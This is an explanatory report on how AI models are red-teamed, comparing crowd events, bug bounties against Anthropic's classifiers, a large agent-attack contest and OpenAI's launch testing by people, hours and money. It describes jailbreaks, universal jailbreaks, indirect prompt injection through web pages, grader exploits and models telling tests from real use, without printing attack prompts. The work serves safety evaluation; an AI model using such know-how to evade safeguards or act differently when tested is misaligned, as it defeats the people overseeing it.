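# Who red-teams AI models, and on what scale: money, people and standards

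## What red-teaming is and how its size is measured

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail, in which people or programs act as an adversary. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which in the 1960s used a "red team" to model Soviet behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security later borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a network with its owner's consent. In artificial intelligence (AI), the target is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers try to make it produce something its developer has ruled out, such as another person's private data or help with a weapon.

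Developers describe their red-teaming in system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its abilities, risks and tests. Most published accounts cover campaigns, which are single exercises with a set scope, start and end. Many take place in the weeks or months before a release. Some companies also keep standing teams, some governments test one model after another, and software can generate attacks around the clock. It is hard to tell whether red-teaming as a whole is as small and episodic as the published campaigns suggest, because the organisations involved seldom give full figures.

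They also don't agree on what the word covers. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentions red-teaming eight times and defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues point out that this leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them, with what resources, and what should happen to the results. Google complained to NIST, the US standards body, that people often use the term as a "catch-all" for AI safety testing. At a workshop in December 2024, people from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best methods, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming broadly, as a systematic process in which dedicated people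 or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse.

Red-teaming differs from benchmarking, penetration testing and auditing. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that every model answers under the same conditions. It is convenient to run, but, as CSET notes in a review of testing software, a static list may miss how a model behaves over a long exchange, and it cannot include a new method of attack until someone updates it. A red teamer can adapt each attempt to the result of the last. In a penetration test, security experts look for vulnerabilities in a particular computer system, whereas red-teaming in its older sense starts from an adversary's aims and means and maps what that adversary could exploit. An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated requirements. Feffer and colleagues relay a warning from security research that people who mistake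 a red-team exercise for an audit may share less about the weaknesses they know of.

In AI, red-teaming overlaps with other kinds of testing. Automated red-teaming, which uses programs and usually other AI models to generate and grade attacks, often works through a fixed list of forbidden requests, much as a benchmark does. CSET also found that testers use the term "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means finding out what a model can do.

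### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its fifty detective novels, and the chatbot must never reveal a murderer. The publisher trains the model to refuse such questions, adds a filter that blocks any answer that names a culprit, and monitors conversations for readers who keep asking. All three are safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse of a model.

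A tester then finds an input that makes the chatbot name the murderer in one book. That input is an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has found or built to make a model do what it should not. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak would make the chatbot give away the endings of most or all of the fifty novels, which is a much larger problem for the publisher than one spoiled book.

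The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of forbidden requests, on which the attacker succeeds under stated rules. The rate depends heavily on those rules. If the tester makes 500 attempts and 25 succeed, covering 20 of the 50 novels, the rate is 5% counted by attempt but 40% counted by novel. A person or a program also has to judge whether a broad hint at the murderer counts as a success. Of the 18 tools in CSET's review that could run tests directly, more than half used an AI model as the judge, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for reasons like these, success rates often cannot support claims that one system is safer than another.

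### Measures of scale

A red-teaming campaign can be large by one measure and small by another. Eight measures allow comparison between cases.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| People | How many testers took part, and of what kind: specialists, crowd workers, the developer's own staff |
| Person-hours | The hours that all testers worked, added together |
| Attacks or computing cost | The number of attempts or, for automated red-teaming, the cost of running the models that generate and grade them |
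| Calendar length | The time from the start of the campaign to its end |
| Repetition | Whether the test recurs, and what sets off a new round |
| Access | What the testers could use: the public product, a programming interface (API), a version without safeguards, or the model's internal parameters |
| Payer | Whether the money came from the developer, a government, donors or the testers themselves |
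| Success | Which event counts as a successful attack, and who judges it |

A hundred volunteers working an hour each supply as many person-hours as one specialist working full-time for two and a half weeks, but they will probably find different things. The results also depend on the team's access, which CSET illustrates with a bank that hires a team to test its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about con artists. If the team has the wrong equipment, it may fail, and the bank will feel safer than it is.

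Repetition is on the list because developers update their models and change the safeguards, and the membership of the red team changes too. CSET therefore calls a red-team result a snapshot, and says anyone who wants to follow a model over time has to repeat the exercise regularly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) likewise describes red-teaming as necessarily cyclical, especially when the structure of the product under test changes.

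### Six early exercises compared

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, applied similar questions to six exercises from 2023 and earlier. Companies ran five of them: Microsoft on Bing Chat, OpenAI on GPT-4, DeepMind on Gopher, and Anthropic on two generations of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The comparison is based on reports and news stories, so it omits anything the companies did not disclose, and it is now dated. It is still useful because it shows clearly what outsiders could and could not learn about the exercises.

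The exercises used three kinds of team. The first consisted of handpicked specialists in fields such as national security, health care and law, who had few limits on time or computing power and sometimes worked on a version of the model without its safeguards. The second was a crowd, either workers from online job platforms or visitors to an event, who had limited time and could reach the model only through an API. The third consisted of language models that attacked a language model, and the limits were the number of prompts and the computing power for retraining.

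Each crowd tester spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. In two of the cases, red-teaming went on for six to seven months before release. These figures are hard to compare because the months are calendar time, not hours worked. A thousand crowd tasks of 40 minutes add up to more than 650 person-hours, while a specialist who works one afternoon a week for six months contributes about 100. The short sessions did visibly affect the findings. Some crowd testers kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce, and risks that take longer to probe may have gone untested.

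The published accounts contained even less information about money. They usually included a figure for crowdworkers, such as hourly pay, but none for specialists or language models. None of the six exercises had complete published costs. Feffer and colleagues saw little danger in publishing cost figures, certainly less than in publishing examples of harmful output, and warned that large hidden costs might prevent anyone except the companies from doing this kind of testing. Only half of the exercises led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. The most open of them produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks.

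All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The developers proposed or made repairs, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to judge whether the repairs worked, and the public could not tell how thorough the testing had been. This is the background to the paper's best-known criticism, that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning that it reassures people more than it protects them. Feffer and colleagues are criticizing how companies and policymakers talk about red-teaming. They do not call the testing itself useless, and they report that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

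### What 3,000 failed attacks can show

The amount of testing matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose testers try a random sample of 3,000 of the attempts that users might make, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of trials gives the same answer. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered may still exist, and that the rule gives an upper bound on how common it is.

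*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures in service by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. At a million attempts a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 successes a day. That is an upper limit, which 3,000 test attempts without a success cannot rule out, and the true number may be far lower or even zero. To lower the limit to one success a day, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites the classical result that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate.

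A related calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much a test that finds no harmful output should change our estimate of a model's harm rate. It compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. After 520 prompts with no harmful output, the size of a well-known public benchmark, the odds of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times what they were. If the higher rate is 1 in 100 instead, 458 such prompts are enough to cut the odds tenfold. A modest test can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur works for the research arm of a security vendor, which has a commercial interest in how people test, but the algebra is simple enough for anyone to check.

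This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent and succeed at a constant rate, but real attackers adapt. They notice which attempt came close, change it and try again, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once a jailbreak works, its finder can reuse it and share it, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 no longer applies to anyone who has it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests models against jailbreaks that the public can already easily obtain and reuse. When a universal jailbreak is circulating, the number of successes per day depends mainly on how many people want to misuse the model and how fast the developer blocks the jailbreak.

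Skilled search also helps defenders. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times out of ten and a safe one only once in ten. If this campaign fails to break a model, that provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 passive prompts at the harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. But they show why the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of a campaign, because if a method breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which can make the count less reliable.

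### Five proposed causes of small, episodic testing

Researchers and testers have pointed to five overlapping reasons why so many published red-teaming campaigns are short, even if large and repeated ones are worth more.

Computing cost is one limit on red-teaming. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), tests that can properly probe a model's hacking skills are becoming too expensive as they grow, because larger tests use more computing power. Christina Knight, speaking to Lawfare about the origins of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, said that many independent researchers lack the computing power for robust safety work. Part of this shortage comes from usage caps that developers set, which a larger budget would not lift. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its cap.

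Expertise is also scarce. Software can take over clearly bounded tasks, but it covers only some of the ways a model can fail, and someone has to decide whether an odd output is a failure. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes a public contest whose judges worked through a weekend without a break to assess each report by hand.

A third explanation is that there is too little money outside the laboratories. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds broad support for large third-party red-teaming programmes but few attempts to run one. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that for a realistic hacking test he would need information about an unpublished software flaw, which sells for $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the independent evaluator METR, considers testers' dependence on AI companies a bigger problem than price. Outside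 testers see unreleased models only if companies let them, so they "have to stay on their good side", and Chan thinks this leads to short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests. Some testers' time with a model has fallen from weeks to days.

The makeup of the internal red team, the developer's own staff who attack its models, may also limit the work. Feffer and colleagues suspect that such a team may never recommend a step as drastic as stopping a release, because its members have conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to act. Employers and clients also set the task. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports an interview with a practitioner who described discussions that stayed within an assigned list of keywords and had no broader goal. This is evidence of how organisations steer testers, but it doesn't prove that different people would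 have found more.

The last proposed cause is that there is no agreed way to measure a finding's value. An attack success rate counts trivial and dangerous lapses equally unless the rules separate them. CSET would like testers to be able to say that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another, which they currently cannot do. A manager deciding whether to delay a release for another month of attacks can estimate what the delay would cost, but has no accepted way to value the flaws the extra month might reveal.

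## Crowds and prizes: DEF CON 2023 and Anthropic's bounties

A developer that wants many people to attack a model can pay all of them for their time or pay only those who find something. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paid for time in an early experiment, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It hired 324 US crowdworkers, almost all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. Anthropic published their 38,961 attacks as a dataset, which made this the most open of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared.

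Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The 17 people from the freelancing site Upwork earned $20 an hour. If Mechanical Turk workers had produced the whole dataset, it would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 and taken at most about 3,900 hours.

About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. Payment by the set rewarded speed, and some workers repeatedly typed the same sentence with one word changed, which added many attacks but little information. It was also hard to tell which attacks had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated how far the attacker had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the five-point rating to success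 or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' own ratings.

The dataset contains 38,961 attacks but does not cover every kind. None of them concerned the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data included code. Anthropic's own staff, attacking the models informally, also found successful kinds of attack that do not appear in the dataset.

### DEF CON 2023

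In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON, in Las Vegas, hosted the Generative Red Team Challenge, which drew a crowd about seven times as large as the previous one. Its organisers were AI Village, which runs the conference's AI programme, and two non-profits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, called it the first public event of its kind. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability. Participants reached them all through Scale AI's testing platform.

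The challenges appeared on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023) followed one participant who got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Austin Carson of SeedAI told KQED that people from different backgrounds use language differently, and the organisers hoped a mixed crowd would try things a company's own testers would not. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

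The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, list 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. That is about eight conversations per person, with nine or ten messages in each. These totals don't show how many of the attacks worked.

Feffer and colleagues, whose comparison includes this event, found that crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. If each of the 2,244 participants had one session of that length, the event supplied between about 1,100 and 1,900 person-hours, and more if anyone came back for another session. Even 1,900 hours is less than a year of full-time work for one person, although the organisers called the event the largest of its kind so far.

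The effort was also spread thinly across models and challenges. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 21 challenges over two and a half days. With eight models, that makes 168 combinations of model and challenge, or about 104 conversations each if they were spread evenly. If all 104 had failed, the rule of three would still have allowed a true success rate of up to about 3%. Participants were collecting points, so the real spread was probably uneven, and some combinations may have received very little attention.

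Public results came long after the event. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* discussed the organisers' transparency report in April 2024, almost eight months after the conference. Developers update their models often, so by then the report may have described versions that many people no longer used. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes a note on how the report was written. The writers included people from Cohere and Google, whose models were being tested. They said they had done the analysis independently, and they sent the report to partners in civil society, government and industry for review before publishing it. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* also reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers said public red-teaming could not replace other measures, and that the exercise had covered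 only text.

The best evidence on what such events achieve is qualitative. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They conclude that the events teach people how to live with generative AI and stay aware of its failures. They also see an imbalance of power, because the public may test only finished systems and has no say during their development. Military and security red teams often uncover problems in how an organisation works, which a visitor typing prompts into a finished chatbot has little chance of finding.

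Singh and colleagues' account suggests that it would be unfair to judge DEF CON only by the number of flaws it found, since the organisers also wanted to bring new people into the field. Singh and colleagues do not try to count flaws per event, and their method could not do so. The event was weaker as a measurement. CyberScoop concluded that the challenge had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and that it would be hard to build a red-teaming industry.

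A second DEF CON challenge set a different task. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner of the prize for best single submission explains that the organisers had moved on from one-off jailbreaks. They now asked participants for flaws that the model card, a published description of what the model should and should not do, did not mention. This may well be a more useful task, but it means that nobody can compare the two events to tell whether models had become harder to break.

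### Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

In a bug bounty, an organisation decides in advance which flaws qualify and how much each is worth, then pays people who report them. Anthropic's best-documented bounty tested a set of safeguards called constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that read a user's messages and Claude's replies, and stop the conversation if they detect forbidden content. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples that it generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects.

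Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Of 800 applicants, they invited 405, including professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. They counted 183 as active, defined as having sent at least 15 queries, at least three of which the classifiers blocked. Testers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered.

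An answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as an average answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to pass that test on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues required this because a beginner who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation that also gives some credit for partial answers, and they call it illustrative. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an attacker can spend extra time on the ones that matter.

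Over two months the participants sent in 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered only six across all their reports.

Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in how it had installed the classifiers. The system kept showing a short stretch of text after a classifier had flagged it. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, although a real attacker could still have exploited it.

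Sharma and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses in the result. The prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it in that form. And many of the best reports exploited flaws in the grading more than they defeated the safeguards. Participants found that very long answers, or answers to a harmless version of the question, could score enough points to count.

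Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a set of classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get through eight questions in order. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in the same post shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count seems to exclude anyone who didn't.

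The classifiers held for five days. On the last two days of the contest, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, which needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

The open crowd's success in the week-long demonstration can't be compared directly with the selected group's failure in the two-month bounty. The demonstration used different questions and graded answers automatically while people worked, whereas most reports in the bounty got one round of feedback and one retry. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week. In normal service, it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

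### What an hour of searching earned

Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who finished the demonstration, or about $14.90 an hour for 3,700 hours of work. Participants could not have expected that much, because Anthropic had promised only $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first with a universal jailbreak, which comes to about $8 an hour. It announced those prizes two days into the demonstration and decided afterwards to pay the other two people.

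The two-month bounty paid somewhat better. Anthropic paid out $95,000, and Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That averages about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29. The estimate of hours relies partly on participants' own reports, which Sharma and colleagues think may have made it too high. Almost $3,000 of the money was for answering surveys about those hours.

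These are low rates for skilled work. The Upwork crowdworkers of 2022 also earned $20 an hour, but they had no special expertise and were certain to be paid. Published accounts of red-teaming rarely give a specialist's fee, so $100 an hour serves here as a round figure for comparison. At that rate, the demonstration's 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000, and the $55,000 would have paid for 550 hours.

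The prize money in the demonstration was divided very unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Four of the 339 participants did well, and the other 335 earned nothing for about 11 hours of work each, if the time was evenly spread. This suits the sponsor, which learns something from every failed attempt in its logs and pays for almost none of them. It works only as long as enough people are willing to take part for reasons other than money.

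### Four rounds with the same method

Anthropic has run the bounty repeatedly. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round on HackerOne, offering early access to a new version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for four versions of the safeguards. Each time, participants had to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An attack counted as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

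| Version of the classifiers | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

This series is stronger evidence than a single campaign because it allows a comparison over time. The rate of high-risk attacks fell from 0.019 per thousand queries for the oldest version to 0.005 for the newest, but that drop is based on very few attacks. If the newest version had been as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

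The rounds also differed. Between the second and third, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. These changes probably made the later rounds more useful for learning what Anthropic most wanted to know, but harder to compare with the earlier ones.

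Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long the successful attacks took to develop. The participants who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest version reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one against the next version took 100 hours. If each jailbreak earned the full $25,000, the successful participants made roughly $900 and $250 an hour, respectively. These rates are far higher than the averages above, which helps explain why skilled people take part.

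Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same every hour, the rule of three works for hours as well as attempts, and gives an upper limit of three finds per 1,736 hours, or about one per 580 hours. One person working full-time would take about fifteen weeks to work 580 hours.

### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

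Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with classifiers against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It reported that it had tested the classifiers internally and run an external bounty, in which over 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not disclose the number of participants or the prize money, so the bounty's cost per hour cannot be calculated.

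This effort was smaller than the earlier bounties, with less than a quarter of the estimated hours of the two-month one, and it tested a more capable model. By the same calculation as before, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one per 330 hours of similar work, or about eight weeks for one person. Anthropic said that it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

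The term had also changed meaning. For Fable 5, a universal jailbreak was any prompt, script or other tool that let a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. This definition suits a model that carries out long tasks on its own better than a list of eight or ten questions does. However, "no universal jailbreak" in 2026 is a different result from "no universal jailbreak" in 2025.

Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with its own red team, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first period of testing, which makes the bounty less reassuring. The institute may have had better people, tools or access than the bounty's participants, but Anthropic did not say which.

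After the release and a dispute over jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic said it would start a HackerOne programme where security researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). This would extend the search for jailbreaks beyond launch, to the model that customers use. Anthropic's system card for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, also lists a live bug bounty among the company's tests of attacks on AI agents.

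### 1.8 million attacks on AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, databases or a web browser. Because agents can do damage by acting, attackers have more to target than a chatbot's answers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan held a contest on its website to attack AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the institute, describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition so far.

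The organisers built 44 simulated workplaces, each with an agent, a set of tools and a policy the agent had to follow. One agent had access to medical records and was not supposed to show anyone another patient's file. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, some not yet released, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. New tasks arrived in four weekly waves. An AI judge gave a verdict within moments, and participants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the UK institute.

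Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model produced every kind of forbidden behaviour at least once. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* instead reports the success rate per session, 12.7%, which is higher because one session can contain many attempts. Attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks that hid instructions in outside material, such as a web page the agent had to read, succeeded in 27.1%.

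Gray Swan's prize pool was $171,800, or less than 10 cents per attempt and about $2.80 per success. Anthropic's two-month bounty paid about $840 per report. The difference is due more to the targets than to how much the sponsors were willing to pay. Gray Swan rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and the first success against a target, which encouraged participants to collect many easy successes. The average participant made around 900 attempts.

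The researchers also used attacks from the month-long contest to build a repeatable test. They ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. Most agents broke their policy on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models often worked on others too, which suggests that models from different developers share weaknesses. The researchers planned to release the test cases publicly but keep the leaderboard private, so that developers could not simply tune their models to known attacks. They also planned to update the leaderboard through further contests.

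### What prizes buy and what they miss

Only two of these exercises have published figures for people, hours and payments together.

| Exercise | People | Hours | Paid to testers | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 2022 | 324 | up to 3,900 (estimate) | $58,000–74,000 (estimate) | at least $15 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 1,100–1,900 (estimate) | no figure | no figure |
| Anthropic's two-month bounty | 183 active | 4,720 (3,242–7,417) | $95,000 | about $20 |
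| Anthropic's demonstration, 2025 | 339 | 3,700 | $55,000 | about $15 |
| Gray Swan contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | no figure | $171,800 | no figure |
| Bounty on Anthropic's final classifiers | no figure | 1,736 | no total; up to $35,000 each | no figure |
| Bounty before Claude Fable 5, 2026 | no figure | over 1,000 | no figure | no figure |

Sponsors are mainly paying for breadth. People no company would have thought to hire try ideas that its own staff had not considered, and sometimes they find a flaw where nobody had asked them to look, such as the mistake in installing Anthropic's classifiers. DEF CON drew twelve times as many people as the two-month bounty, but they spent less than half as many hours in total, so it was better suited to finding many shallow problems than a few deep ones.

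Prizes also motivate people, though it is hard to say how much. Many of Ganguli and colleagues' workers enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful, and Anthropic's demonstration had participants before it had prizes. Money may direct effort more than it creates it. Participants do what earns the payment, which isn't always what the organizers want. Crowdworkers repeated one sentence because Anthropic paid them by the set, and bounty hunters padded their answers because the grader rewarded length. Free access to a model also attracts people with no interest in red-teaming, and Cunningham and colleagues excluded from their query counts anyone whose messages the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less.

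Participants are likely to leave anything outside the rules unexamined. A bounty for answers about weapons gives them no reason to look for privacy leaks or bad medical advice. They may also stop too early. Sharma and colleagues paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and they note that people might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue.

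A participant who spends 60 hours on a promising idea and gets nowhere usually earns nothing, so participants have reason to abandon slow lines of attack for quick ones. The company's logs record the attempts, but not why the person gave up or what they would have tried next with another month. A specialist on a day rate is paid for the time either way, so they can keep going and write a useful report about an approach that failed.

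Bounty participants tested Anthropic's two-stage classifiers with 569,000 queries and did not find a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The top reward at that stage was $35,000, which may be too little to attract such work from people who earn nothing if they fail.

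## Testing tied to a launch: OpenAI's external red-teaming

OpenAI has organised much of its external red-teaming around launches. It picks testers for their expertise and gives them a model or product it is preparing to release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the programme to DALL-E 2, a 2022 model that makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI had made preliminary risk assessments for the earlier models GPT-3 and Codex.

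A press article in the AI Incident Database reports that OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to test DALL-E 2 in February 2022. Testers found a kind of request that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before releasing the system. In 2023 OpenAI publicly invited experts from many fields to join a Red Teaming Network, a pool of outsiders who would help test its models.

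### Disclosures from DALL-E 2 to GPT-6 Astra

The table covers seven launches and draws on system cards, other OpenAI publications and press reports. A dash marks a missing detail that OpenAI may have published elsewhere. "Not given" marks a detail that OpenAI's account of the outside jailbreak testing omits.

| Launch | Outside testers | Hours worked | Period | Fields or topics | Version tested |
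|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | 23 researchers | – | From February 2022 | – | Before release |
| GPT-4, 2023 | – | – | Six months, according to press reports | Natural sciences, cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour | – |
| DALL-E 3, 2023 | – | – | – | Misinformation, bias | – |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 people | – | Early March to late June | Speakers of 45 languages | Successive versions, then the iPhone app |
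| o1, 2024 | – | – | – | Jailbreaks, attack planning, natural sciences, AI research | – |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations, according to a security vendor | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations, headcount not given | Not given | Not given | Jailbreaks, including for cyberattacks | Model with safeguards, through a testing API |

The most detailed account concerns GPT-4o, a model that can listen and speak. OpenAI reports that the model's external testers came from 29 countries and worked in four phases. Ten of them tried early versions in the first phase. Testers used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app for the last. Testing of the API was still going on when OpenAI wrote the system card.

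Even this account doesn't give the hours worked. The total would be 1,600 person-hours if 100 people each worked one hour a week for 16 weeks, or 400 if each worked only four hours altogether. Both figures are well below the estimated 4,720 hours spent on Anthropic's two-month bounty, but OpenAI's actual total could be higher than either. OpenAI reportedly gave 16 researchers with PhDs 40 hours to test another product, ChatGPT agent, which comes to 640 person-hours if each had the full 40.

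By 2026 OpenAI was reporting the computing time used for automated attacks, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts at more than 700,000 hours in total. Penligent, a security vendor, says that four private red-teaming organisations also tested the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions four such organisations too, but not how many people they assigned or how long those people worked, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI used more human effort on Astra than on GPT-4o.

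### How a campaign works

OpenAI's own staff start a campaign by deciding which harms to look at first and who might cause them, based on early test results and what they expect the model to be able to do. Each area gets a guiding question. In cybersecurity, testers might ask whether the model makes an attack faster, cheaper or possible for someone with less skill.

These questions determine whom OpenAI recruits. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the chance that a model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and how the model portrayed different groups of people. OpenAI writes the first list of questions, which the outside testers can widen or sharpen once they start.

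OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will get. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model could do if misused and leaves time to change its training. But early versions are harder to use, may not show everything the finished model can do, and sometimes need special setup by engineers. The findings may also be obsolete by the release, because a model later trained to refuse certain requests may no longer give the answers testers got.

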